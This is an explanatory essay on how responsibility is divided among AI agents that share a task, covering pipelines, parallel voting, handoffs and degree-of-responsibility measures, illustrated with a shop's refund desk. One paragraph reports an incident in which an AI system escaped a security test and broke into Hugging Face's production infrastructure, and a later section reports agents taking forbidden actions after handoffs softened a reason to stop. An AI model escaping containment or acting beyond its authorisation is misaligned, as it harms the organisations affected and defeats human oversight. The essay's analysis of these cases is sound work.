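# How responsibility is divided among AI agents that share a task

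## Three ways to share a task, and four meanings of responsibility

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on one task. Dividing responsibility among them means deciding, before the work starts, which agent produces or checks each part. It also means working out, after a failure, which agent caused it and which person or company answers for it. Most of the terms for assigning work come from software companies, while those for blame and compensation come from law, philosophy and political theory, and the two sets do not correspond neatly.

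### Agents and their arrangements

An agent here is a language model (software that produces text in response to text) to which a developer has given a role, instructions and usually some tools, such as a database search or access to a payment system. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announces a toolkit for building multi-agent systems, and its sample code sets up a researcher, a coder and a manager that all call the same model. The researcher differs from the coder in its name, a line or two of instructions and the lack of a tool for running code. So the boundary between two agents' jobs may be a single sentence of English, and a vague sentence leaves that boundary unclear.

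An online shop might use AI agents to handle refunds. A customer sends a claim and a photograph of the receipt, and the shop refunds any item returned within 30 days of purchase. The shop could divide this work among the agents in three ways.

In a **sequential pipeline**, each agent works on the previous agent's output. An intake agent reads the claim and the receipt and fills in a form. A policy agent reads the form and decides whether the shop owes a refund. A payment agent then sends the money. The developer sets the order in advance, and an early mistake becomes part of the next agent's input.

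In a **parallel fan-out**, several agents work at the same time, on the same question or on separate parts of a task. In the shop's parallel version, three agents read the same receipts independently. An aggregator, which can be another agent or a fixed rule such as a majority vote, then merges their findings into one result. Microsoft recommends this design when several views of the same input are useful. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives an example with separate parts, in which one agent searches code for security holes while others look at its tests, style and architecture. Anthropic also warns that when one long-running parallel worker affects another's work, neither is aware of it, and their results may conflict.

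In a **supervised system**, a supervisor (an agent or a human) assigns work to other agents, reviews it or can stop it. At the refund desk, an orchestrating agent receives each claim, assigns the reading, the decision and the payment to other agents, and collects the results. A human employee approves any payment above $500. The supervising agent can have wide latitude. In the version Microsoft calls Magentic, a manager agent draws up the plan, assigns the specialists, checks progress after every round and rewrites the plan when the team stalls. The developer sets limits (ten rounds, in the sample code) and leaves the rest to the manager. Microsoft also lets developers mark a tool as needing human approval, so that the workflow pauses for a person's review before the tool runs.

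Besides these three designs, Anthropic also describes agents that react to events on a shared message channel, and agents that read and write a common store with no coordinator. Production systems often combine several patterns. In an example from Microsoft (2025), agents search and summarise in parallel, and the result goes either straight to publication or through sequential human review. Some real systems are simpler than the refund desk. Microsoft's *Orchestration Patterns for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a retailer's chatbot that sent each query to one specialised agent, with nothing to merge afterwards. A shop that built a full desk would probably combine all three designs, with several readers feeding a policy agent under an orchestrator, and a person at the end for large refunds.

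### One wrong refund, four answers

The word "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this in 1968 with a story about a drunken sea captain, quoted in full in Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because it was his job, and for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it. He claimed that the winter storms were responsible. The courts also found him responsible, meaning that he had to face punishment and pay. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt Hart's list to AI and ask what kind of party can be responsible in each sense. Four senses matter most for agents that share a task, and a different party can be responsible in each sense for a single bad refund.

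Suppose the pipeline refunds $240 for a coat. The customer bought it on 12 March and requested the refund on 20 May, 69 days later and outside the 30-day limit. The receipt was creased, and the intake agent read "Mar" as "May".

*Task responsibility* is the duty, assigned before the work starts, to produce or check a stated part of it. The shop's instructions told the policy agent to check every date against the receipt before deciding, so the policy agent was responsible for the check that failed. "Duty" has a weak sense here. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems can have tasks but no legal or moral duties, because no legal system treats them as persons and, in their view, AI systems cannot choose to act differently. The shop still has the duty to run its refund desk properly.

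*Causal responsibility* is an agent's contribution to an outcome, judged by what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. It is usually assessed with the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. If the intake agent had written "12 March", the policy agent would have refused the claim, so the intake agent caused the refund. The test also counts the payment agent as a cause, since no money moves without a transfer, even though that agent did exactly what it was there to do. Porter and colleagues accept this. Their account requires only that a party be *a* cause, and they set aside the long-running debate over which cause matters most.

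*Accountability* is the obligation to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever is entitled to ask for an explanation, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on possible consequences because without them an explanation is only information. An agent that prints its reasons on request therefore supplies only information. At the shop, the customer service manager has to explain the $240 to the finance director, and the manager's bonus or job can suffer.

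*Liability* is the legal obligation to compensate or be penalised for harm. If the shop bought its desk from a software vendor, and the vendor's contract promised accurate reading of receipts, the vendor may owe the shop the money. (Which company pays in less convenient cases is a matter of product law, negligence and contract terms.)

The policy agent had the task, the intake agent caused the loss, the manager must explain it and the vendor may have to pay. These findings are connected, but none settles the others. Porter and colleagues treat causing a harm as necessary for liability and moral responsibility but sufficient for neither. This usefully corrects the habit of treating "what caused this?" as an accusation. They mention that investigators in England's health service are advised to avoid the word "cause" because people hear blame in it. The causal requirement has an exception that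 matters a good deal for agents. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI systems, points out that the law can hold a party vicariously responsible for a harm it did not help cause. The standard case is an employer who pays for harm caused by an employee's negligence.

### The problem of many hands

The four answers are easy to find when there is one careless agent and one clear contract, but they become harder to find as more agents contribute. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the same difficulty among public officials in 1980, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, and called it "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. The usual responses assign responsibility by rank or to the group as a whole, and Thompson thought both distort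 the idea of responsibility. He wanted to judge officials personally, by asking whether they caused the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applies this approach to large organisations and examines the excuses their members give. The hardest to dismiss is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." It may well be true, since people in organisations are often interchangeable. But if it excuses one person, it excuses each of the others too, and nobody is responsible. The design of the parallel refund desk can produce this situation. Suppose all three reading agents misread the coat receipt and the aggregator follows the majority. If any one of them had read it correctly, the vote would still have been two to one for May. Under the but-for test, then, none of the three agents caused the mistake, although together they produced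 it.

Thompson widens the test to cover outcomes that have more causes than they need. Porter and colleagues suggest a standard from legal theory that applies directly to the vote. It counts an act as a cause if the act is a necessary element of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. Any two misreadings are enough to decide the vote, and each is necessary within that pair, so all three agents count as causes. Working out how much each contributed requires a separate calculation.

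Thompson also advises investigators to describe the outcome narrowly. "The environmental harm from the oil spill" may have no identifiable author, but "the failure to take the usual safety precautions" may have one. Similarly, the coat refund as a whole has several causes, but the wrong month on the form has only one. Thompson concedes that after a real disaster, the combined faults of all the individuals can still fall well short of the damage. He therefore proposes that an organisation name overseers in advance, give them the knowledge and independence to monitor how it works, and make them answerable if they fail to fix what is broken. He acknowledges that this addresses the problem of too many hands by adding more people, with more precisely defined duties.

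Bovens sets out four ways a forum can deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold to account the organisation as a single body, the person at the top, any member for the conduct of the whole, or each member for his or her own contribution. He considers the last approach the most morally adequate because it bases judgment on what each person did. This approach fails for a team of software agents, because an investigator may trace every agent's contribution and still have no one to question or sanction.

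DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that an agent has no career or professional standing to lose and that the threat of prison cannot deter it. Engineers can retrain it, restrict its tools or switch it off, but these measures alter a product rather than give the agent a consequence to weigh before it acts. The paper's main example is a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI system escaped from an internal security test and broke into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days. No human had directed the individual steps, but people had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, lowered its refusals of hacking requests and relied on containment that failed.

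One objection is that regulating the firm is enough, since nobody holds an autopilot accountable either. DeBardeleben partly agrees. Liability gives a firm reason to take care, but it affects an agent's action only through controls the firm has already built, so if the firm has built none, liability has an effect only after the damage.

Agents are also copied and replaced in a way that officials are not. A call to a language model often has no memory of earlier calls unless developers add it, and in the orchestrated design that Anthropic describes, a subagent terminates once it returns its result. By the time the shop's finance director asks about the coat, all that remains of the intake agent that misread the receipt may be a model name and a set of instructions, which the shop has since used to start thousands of other agents. If the three parallel readers run on the same model, asking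 which one was at fault may be less useful than asking why someone chose three copies of one model to check each other.

Responsibility also depends on what each agent can see. A subagent in Anthropic's orchestrated design works in its own context window, the text the model can take into account at one time, and after several handoffs critical details often get lost or summarised away. Suppose the intake agent passed on the completed form but left out the photograph of the receipt. The policy agent was then supposed to check the date but had no way to do so. Porter and colleagues require that a task be achievable for whoever receives it, and this one was not. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and any negligence here was on the part of the person who designed the form.

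A single agent's action can also have several sources. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the text that the model generates, and input from tools, sensors and other agents. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that delegation scatters the decision, the evidence for it and the responsibility for it, especially where work crosses from one company's software into another's. His analysis is conceptual, with no measurements of working systems, but the coat refund shows that three agents and one missing photograph are enough to cause this scattering.

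A scheme for dividing responsibility among agents has to establish who owned the part that failed. *What's my role?* lists the ways ownership can go wrong: nobody was given the task, two parties were, or the party who had it was never told. The scheme also has to determine whose act changed the outcome, including in cases like the three-way vote, where no single correction would have helped. It has to identify who could have caught the error, and assigning a checker does little by itself. Anthropic warns that a verifier with no criteria beyond "is this good?" will approve whatever it receives, and in the supervised version of the desk, the human approver would never have seen a $240 refund because it fell below the $500 limit. Since the agents cannot answer for any of this, the scheme has to name a person or company that does.

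## Who owns each stage of a sequential pipeline

An agent that owns a stage of a pipeline can have three separate duties: to answer for its own output given the input it received, to check that input before relying on it, and to pass on whatever the next agent needs. An instruction such as "decide whether the shop owes a refund" covers only the first duty, so a developer who writes nothing more leaves the other two unassigned.

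### Three duties and one misread date

On the coat claim, the misread form showed a purchase on 12 May, only eight days before the customer asked for the refund. The policy agent was right to approve the claim based on that form, but it also had instructions to compare the date with the receipt and failed to do so.

The intake agent plainly got its own output wrong. If the crease left the month barely legible and "May" was only the likelier reading, the agent also failed to pass on its uncertainty, and the policy agent received a guess presented as a fact. The designer is partly at fault if the form had no space to record a doubtful reading.

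So the mistake belongs to the intake agent if ownership means producing the output, and to the policy agent if it means checking it. The shop can settle this in advance by writing the duties down. Becattini, Verdecchia and Vicario (2026), in *An Accountability-Based Architectural Tactic for Agent Cooperation in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose storing each duty in measurable terms, as a relationship between an agent that delegates or oversees the work and an agent that is responsible for it. In one of their examples, an architect agent supervises a programmer agent whose automated tests must cover at least 85% of its code. The equivalent entry at the refund desk would require the policy agent to make one date comparison per claim, which the shop could count. Becattini and colleagues tried the design on a team of software-writing agents and found that they could add an agent without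 rewriting the coordinating code. This result doesn't show how well such entries settle arguments about fault.

### Naming the first uncorrected mistake

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) describes a short procedure, called a blame function, for finding where a failure began. In the paper's pipeline, three agents answer the same multiple-choice question in turn. A planner proposes an answer, and an executor sees the question and the planner's answer before giving its own. A critic then sees the question and both earlier answers and gives a third, which becomes the pipeline's output.

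The function compares the planner's, executor's and critic's answers with the known right one. It flags a planner error if the planner was wrong. It records a repair if the executor turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a harm if it turned a right answer into a wrong one. It compares the critic with the executor in the same way. The function assigns an origin to the error only when the published answer is wrong. The origin is the critic if the executor was right, the executor if the planner was right and the executor wrong, and the planner if both were wrong. A failed run can take four forms because the planner and executor can each be right or wrong.

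| Planner | Executor | Critic | Named origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | wrong | critic |
| wrong | right | wrong | critic |
| right | wrong | wrong | executor |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | planner |

The origin of a pipeline's error is the earliest stage whose mistake no later stage corrected, which is not always the first stage to make a mistake. If the answer is wrong after the planner, right after the executor and wrong again after the critic, the error originates with the critic, because the executor had already corrected the planner's mistake.

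Barrak ran the procedure with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight combinations, some using one model in every role and others mixing models. The benchmark questions included 127 on programming (PythonIO), 283 on logic (LogiQA) and 263 from standardised exams (AGIEval). Each combination ran once as a simple pipeline, where every agent passes on the question and its current answer, and once as an "accountable" pipeline with defined roles and a fixed handoff format. The accountable version was more accurate in 17 of the 24 comparisons, less accurate in five and equal in two. Accuracy rose most on the programming questions with Claude in all three roles, from 61.4% to 97.6%. However, Gemini alone answered 92.4% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 93.5% for the best accountable pipeline, and the accountable pipelines cost about two to three times as much as single models.

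Planners differed widely. On the exam questions, GPT-4o gave a wrong first answer in 40.5% of cases, Claude in 13.4% and Gemini in 7.4%. The later roles had these repair and harm rates, in per cent:

| Model | Executor repaired | Executor harmed | Critic repaired | Critic harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27 | 0.25 | 2.66 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01 | 0.25 | 3.04 | 1.90 |
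| GPT-4o | 2.28 | 1.33 | 5.20 | 0.89 |

Barrak concludes that Claude is the best executor and that the planner matters most. However, the repair rates appear to be shares of all the exam questions a model handled in that role (10.01% is 79 of 789), not shares of the wrong answers that reached it. Gemini also had fewer errors to repair, because it never worked as executor behind GPT-4o, the planner that made the most. If each planner's errors were spread evenly over its combinations, Claude was still the best executor but repaired only about half of the wrong answers it received, compared with about one in seven for Gemini and one in twelve for GPT-4o.

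The blame function has no flag for those misses. It records neither a repair nor a harm for an executor that leaves a wrong answer wrong, just as for one that leaves a right answer right. At the refund desk, the intake agent would be the origin of the bad refund, and the policy agent would have no fault recorded, even though its job included the check. A reader could still find the miss by looking for a planner error with no repair after it. The rule also treats the planner as the origin when the three agents give three different wrong answers, even though the wrong answer the critic publishes is different from the planner's.

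The procedure needs a known right answer, and Barrak acknowledges that a working system often has none. The paper suggests using software tests, a separate verifying agent, or a check on whether a model gives the same answer repeatedly. A quiz needs only one answer key because every stage answers the same question. The refund desk's stages produce a form, a decision and a transfer, so the shop would need three keys. It would also have to choose what counts as the right decision, since the policy agent's decision was correct based on the form but wrong based on the true purchase date. The rule cannot settle that choice, because it depends on whether the policy agent had a duty to check the date.

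### Charging the last stage that could have prevented the harm

The opposite rule assigns responsibility to the last stage that could have prevented the harm. In every row of the first table above, that would be the critic, provided it could have known better.

The results for the simple pipelines give this rule some support, since the last stage largely decided the score on the programming questions. Gemini alone scored 99.2% on these questions, and GPT-4o alone scored 69.3%. The simple pipeline that began with Gemini and ended with GPT-4o scored 71.7%, so GPT-4o presumably overturned many correct answers. All three simple pipelines that ended with Gemini scored 99.2%, including one that began with GPT-4o.

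*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly, using invented office tasks. In each task, a reviewing agent had correctly found a reason to stop, such as a missing security approval for a document about to leave the company. A handoff then passed this finding to an executing agent, which chose an action. Many handoffs still mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality to complete later. The researchers ran each of 64 such handoffs through two executor set-ups, and the executors took the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. The rate dropped to 1.6% when the researchers changed only the instructions, telling the executor to check for a visible authorisation.

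The last stage could have prevented nearly all of these failures, but that alone does not make it to blame for them. In the original runs, the agent followed its instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and to let mere caveats pass, so the person who wrote those instructions was more to blame than the agent.

"Able" therefore has to mean more than being last in line. The refund desk's payment agent acted last and could have withheld the money, but it had only an approved claim for $240. A fair version of the rule would hold a later stage responsible only if it had the authority to stop, access to the fact that should have stopped it, and an instruction to check. The policy agent meets all three conditions if the receipt was attached. If the photograph never reached it, no later stage meets them, and the rule holds nobody responsible.

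The two rules suggest different repairs. The first-error rule suggests fixing how the intake agent reads dates, and the last-chance rule suggests a better check before the money goes out. The check is probably quicker to install, but Sun and colleagues found a problem with relying on it alone. With the new instructions the executors behaved well, yet 95.3% of the handoffs still presented the reason to stop as something weaker, so any other agent that read them would start from the same damaged record. Likewise, if a policy agent refuses the coat refund but leaves 12 May on the form, an agent that later uses the form to arrange an exchange will repeat the mistake. It seems better to record both the original error and the missed check than to use either rule to blame a single agent, although calculating how much blame each deserves takes a further step.

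### When the deciding stage never saw the fact

Both rules have problems when a stage fails by leaving something out. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) simulated bank analysts checking a customer's identity and looking for signs of money laundering. They compared three arrangements: a single agent doing everything, a pipeline of intake, research and decision, and an orchestrator with subagents that each had a limited set of tools. In the pipeline, each later stage received the previous stage's written summary but none of the conversation or tool results behind it. Every agent had the bank's policy manual and a line in its instructions saying it was accountable for its actions.

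The tasks were 100 variants of five scenarios, run on two models, Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-4.1-mini. In the hardest scenarios, a decisive fact had to cross two handoffs to reach the agent that should act on it. Li and Wang counted how many of the facts that an agent had discovered were then lost on the way:

| Arrangement | Qwen2.5-32B | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0 of 16 | 0 of 27 |
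| Three-stage pipeline | 9 of 16 (56%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Orchestrator and subagents | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single agent's zeros are guaranteed because it has no handoff at which to lose anything. With Qwen, the orchestrated team discovered decisive facts in 27 of 100 cases across all scenarios, compared with 16 for the single agent, but then lost most of those facts.

Losing facts made some decisions too lenient and others too strict. In one scenario, a company had a hidden owner whom the bank had to screen. When the orchestrated Qwen team lost that fact, nobody screened the owner. In another, a customer shared a name with a politically exposed person (someone whose public office calls for extra checks), but their dates of birth and nationalities did not match. The team lost the mismatch in 14 of the 16 cases where it had found one, and an innocent customer's case was sent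 for escalation.

These numbers do not show how much the handoffs reduced compliance, because compliance was rare even with a single agent. Only 8 of 596 runs finished the task with no critical violation and the correct decision about escalation. In each group of about 100 runs, 37 to 54 ended early at the 25-step limit. The stronger of the two models, gpt-4.1-mini, lost so few facts that Li and Wang think the rate might be tolerable in some settings. They did not test the strongest models available.

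The experiment does show how a stage can make a forbidden decision because another stage left out a fact. Li and Wang write that "the component that violates is not the component that failed." They also say that no individual component acted wrongly, which is harder to accept. The pipeline's first agent had the fact and the policy manual, and it was told in its instructions that the next stage would receive only its summary, so leaving the fact out was a failure on its part. By Thompson's standard, the deciding agent's ignorance mostly excuses it, because it could not question the customer. But it may have been able to repeat a database search, and it has no excuse for missing a fact that one routine search would have turned up.

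The first-error rule would probably blame the wrong agent here. A summary that leaves out the hidden owner may contain no false statement, so an investigator who compares each output with the truth finds no error until the final decision. The last-chance rule, read loosely, also blames the agent that made that decision. Tracing the missing fact through the pipeline works better than checking each output. The investigator asks which agent was supposed to obtain the fact, whether it did, whether it sent the fact to the right place, and whether the receiver used it. Responsibility starts at the first of these steps that failed.

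Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, built a system that checks much the same things while the agents are still working. A named role must produce each fact the task requires. The system then distinguishes facts that never appeared from those that went to the wrong agent and those that arrived but went unused. If past trials suggest a repair is worth the risk, it requests the missing fact or adds it to the message. On a benchmark of agents exchanging information, this raised the success rate from 63.3% to 75.6% with one model and from 68.9% to 77.8% with another. Su and colleagues point out that an omitted fact may not matter to the result, so finding a gap in a handoff does not prove that the gap caused the failure.

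An audit in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test in which AI agents build business software, gives a rough idea of where such faults lie. A coordinating agent delegates programming to a coding agent that sees only what the coordinator writes. The researchers checked whether 292 of the resulting programs used the correct names for the data fields they had to read or return, and found 54 failures. In 29 of them, the coordinator had found the name but didn't pass it on. In 19, it had never found the name. In only six, the coding agent had received the name and made the mistake itself. Someone who read only the faulty code would have blamed the coding agent for all 54. The newest models did much better. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost a field name in 18 programs each, while GPT-OSS-120B lost it in eight of 18.

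### What a fair handoff contains

Each of an agent's duties requires something from the previous stage's handoff. The agent can answer for its output only if the handoff includes the facts its decision depends on. It can check those facts only if it can reach their source, and it can stop the work only if it knows when it should do so.

Exact wording is safer than paraphrase for passing on facts. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, had the first agent quote each of a user's requirements word for word and add a condition that software could test. Code deleted any quotation that did not occur in the original request. The results without an attacker were mixed. Two of the small models committed somewhat more violations with this format than with an ordinary structured handoff (11.1% against 2.8%, and 16.7% against 8.3%), though the researchers did not test whether the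 difference could be chance. With a third model, the remaining violations disappeared once the researchers replaced its list of requirements with a perfect one. A handoff can arrive intact and still contain the first agent's mistakes, just as "12 May" would reach the policy agent unaltered.

The form therefore has to include the photograph of the receipt, or a link to it that the policy agent can open. Longer pipelines also need to pass on the original records, because each agent may be summarising the previous agent's summary. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), chains of eight agents played small games with hidden rules, and each agent left the next a note of at most 300 characters. With all six models, the chains learned less than a single agent that kept its whole history. In the games where this gap was largest, letting each note's writer read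 the full record of earlier games closed 70% to 82% of it, with notes of the same length. Those agents had to work out rules over several rounds, which is harder than copying a date, so at the refund desk the result would apply more to a suspicion that one customer keeps returning worn clothes.

A receiver also needs to know how far to trust each statement. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) points out that in a free-form summary nobody can tell a statement backed by system records from one that rests on the sender's memory. *Handoff Debt* (2026), which concerns programming agents that take over unfinished work, includes a sample handoff that separates the two. One part lists the changed files and the latest test result, taken from the system, and the other holds the previous agent's notes, including what it was still unsure about. Adding "month partly hidden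 by crease" to the coat form would have shifted much of the responsibility to the policy agent, which would then have approved the refund despite a warning.

*Facts Without Rules* (2026) found that summaries tend to keep the information a later agent needs to act but drop the limits on how it may use that information, leaving the agent unable to tell that a limit existed. Sun and colleagues describe a reason to stop in four fields: that the action must not go ahead, what is missing, who has the authority to supply it, and what the agent may do in the meantime. Restoring all four to the damaged handoffs cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. The rate was 7.0% when only the order to stop was missing, and zero when any one of the other three fields was missing.

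A handoff should still name the responsible authority, even though doing so made no difference in that last result to whether the agent stopped. Without the name, nobody downstream knows who can let the work continue. In the main experiment by Sun and colleagues, handoffs that left an approval to an unnamed person later in the process led to forbidden actions in 60.8% of cases, more than any other kind of distortion they compared there.

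Finally, the handoff rules should specify when the next agent becomes the owner. The workflow language in *XFlow* (2026) separates the order of execution from the transfer of responsibility. A developer names the receiving agent and a condition, and responsibility moves only when the condition is met. The change is entered in a record that others can audit. The shop could require a complete form with a readable receipt attached. A claim that arrived without a receipt would then go back to the intake agent, which would still own it.

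## Parallel agents and the aggregator that merges their work

Parallel agents either do separate parts of a task or all answer the same question. An agent that does a separate part is responsible for it, much as an agent in a pipeline is responsible for its stage. When the agents answer the same question and a vote decides the result, the usual test for who caused a mistake can fail to identify any of them.

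### Separate parts and the gaps between them

Suppose the shop splits the work on each claim among three agents. One reads the date on the receipt, another compares the price with the catalogue, and a third searches the customer's account for earlier refunds. If the date agent writes "May" for "Mar", it alone is responsible for the mistake, because the other two had no duty to look at the date.

Some mistakes happen because no agent was given a necessary task. The shop might refuse refunds on clearance items but not assign any agent to check for them. All three agents could then do their jobs perfectly and the shop would still refund a clearance coat. Whoever divided the work is responsible for that omission, which may be the developer or an orchestrating agent that drew up the plan.

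Whoever merges the results is usually responsible for catching contradictions. If the date agent reports 12 May and the account agent reports an order placed on 12 March, only the aggregator sees both findings, so it should notice the conflict. If the account agent was instructed to report only earlier refunds, the aggregator never receives the order date, and the person who wrote those instructions is at fault.

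When several agents edit the same files, Anthropic calls for a careful division of the work and a way to resolve conflicts. In its code review example, a security agent may find a login flaw that also matters to the agent judging the architecture. The orchestrator has to recognise the connection and pass the finding to that agent.

A partly specified division of work may be worse than a loose one. In simulations by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, agents with ambiguous instructions sometimes duplicated each other's work, and they did worst when the instructions were moderately ambiguous. Agents with clear roles followed orders and those with very loose roles organised themselves, but when instructions were partial, the agents' attempts to adapt clashed with the roles they had.

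### Why the but-for test fails for a vote

If all three readers of the coat receipt wrongly write 12 May and a majority decides the date, none of them is a cause under the but-for test, because correcting any one reader would still leave a two-to-one vote for 12 May.

*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) separates three kinds of responsibility that the but-for test conflates. An agent is actively responsible if its own action brought about the outcome, passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome while everyone else acted as they did, and contributively responsible if it belonged to a group that brought about the outcome. The three readers are only contributively responsible. This result agrees with the legal standard that Porter and colleagues suggest, under which all three misreadings count as causes. However, contributive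 responsibility is all or nothing, so it doesn't measure how responsible each reader is.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that keeps the but-for question but relaxes the conditions for asking it. The investigator may first imagine that some other facts were different, and then ask whether the act would have decided the outcome. Chockler and Halpern (2018) explain this with elections in *Responsibility and Blame*. At the refund desk, if the second reader had written "March", the vote would have been two to one for May. If the first reader had then also written "March", the shop would have refused the claim. The first reader is therefore a cause of the refund, and by the same reasoning so are the other two.

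Without some limit, this freedom would make nearly everything a cause. Chockler and Halpern show the limit with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the plain but-for test. But if Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have broken only if Suzy threw, so her throw is a cause.

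To test Billy the same way, the investigator imagines that Suzy had not thrown. Under the definition, the bottle must still break when the investigator restores facts from the actual case, such as the fact that Billy's rock hit nothing. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock doesn't hit, the bottle stays whole, so Billy is not a cause. By the same reasoning, a fourth reader that also wrote "May", but whose report arrived after the vote had closed, did not cause the refund.

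### Measuring how close each vote came to deciding

Chockler and Halpern turn this definition into a number. Let *k* be the fewest other changes an investigator must imagine before an agent's act decides the outcome. The agent's degree of responsibility is

1/(*k* + 1),

or zero if its act was not a cause at all.

Their example is an election with eleven voters. If Mr B wins 11–0, five of his other supporters must switch sides before any one supporter's vote becomes decisive, so *k* is 5 and each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If he wins 6–5, every supporter's vote is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of the six has degree 1. The five who voted against him have degree 0.

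When all three receipt readers write "May", one other reader must change its answer before any given reader is decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If two write "May" and one correctly writes "March", the two wrong readers each have degree 1 and the correct reader has degree 0.

| Vote | Other changes needed (*k*) | Degree of each voter on the winning side | Sum of the degrees |
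|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 3–0 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| 2–1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The sums differ from one because the measure does not divide a fixed total among the readers. If each reader came from a different supplier and the shop charged every supplier its reader's degree times $240, it would collect $360 after the 3–0 vote and $480 after the 2–1 vote. A shop that wants to split a fixed amount needs another method, such as the Shapley value. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value so that the shares add up to a set total.

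*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) cites evidence that degrees of responsibility qualitatively match how people allocate responsibility. Chockler and Halpern are more cautious and concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. A sole voter who wins 1–0 and a supporter in a 100–99 vote both have degree 1, though most people would probably hold the sole voter more responsible. They also point out that American courts often refuse to reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility when another also caused the harm.

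A designer can use the same number before anything goes wrong. Chockler and Halpern suggest it as a measure of fault tolerance, since the failure of a component with degree 1 would by itself change the result. When all three readers get the date right, each has degree 1/2, and the desk's answer would still be right if one of them had misread it.

### The changes an investigator may imagine

An agent's degree of responsibility depends on which changes the investigator treats as possible, as weighted votes show. *AgentFugue* (2026) describes an aggregation rule that weights each answer by the agent's stated confidence. Suppose the three readers all write "May", with confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. If readers can change their month but not their confidence, the 0.9 reader decides the result alone because it outweighs the other two combined. It has degree 1 and the others have degree 0.

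Now suppose the confidences could also have been different. If the 0.9 reader had written "March" with confidence 0.6, "May" would have won by 0.8 to 0.6, and either of the other readers could have reversed that by switching. Each of them is one change away from deciding the date, so each has degree 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) has a matching case in which one voter controls a block of votes and may split it. The other voter has degree 1/2, even with a single vote against a block of 1,000. That seems generous to the block voter, which is a reason to state the assumed changes next to any degree.

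In practice, the most important assumption is that one reader could have been right while the others were wrong. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents are not independent voters, because they often share training data and react to prompts in the same way. Unanimous mistakes are fairly common. In one test in *MOSAIC* (2026), when three specialised agents agreed on an answer, they were right 82.92% of the time, so about one unanimous answer in six was wrong.

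If the shop's three readers are copies of one model, a crease that fools one of them may well fool them all. Chockler and Halpern allow an investigator to exclude unreasonable combinations of facts, and "two copies fooled, the third not" may be one. A different choice of model is a more natural change to imagine here. If another model would have read "Mar" correctly, choosing it would have corrected all three readings, so the choice passes the plain but-for test and has a degree of responsibility of 1. The person who made that choice is more responsible than any of the readers.

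Whether that person deserves blame depends on what they knew. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible before acting. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has a live bullet and no shooter knows which, the one who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0. If each shooter thinks every rifle is equally likely to be the live one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

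A lawyer might prefer to judge by what the agent *should* have known, as with a doctor who never checked for a well-documented side effect. A developer who never imagined that three copies could fail together has no blame by his own beliefs, but he has a good deal by the beliefs he would have held after testing the readers on a few creased receipts.

### Aggregators that count, choose or write

A fixed voting rule leaves the aggregator no discretion, so the person who chose the rule is responsible for how it merges the answers. Suppose two readers write "May" with confidence 0.4 each and the third writes "March" with confidence 0.9. A simple majority gives "May" and a refund. A confidence-weighted vote gives "March", by 0.9 to 0.8, and a refusal. If the developer chose the simple majority, that choice caused the refund in the but-for sense. If all three readers had written "May", the choice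 would have made no difference, because any rule that picks one of the submitted answers would have picked "May".

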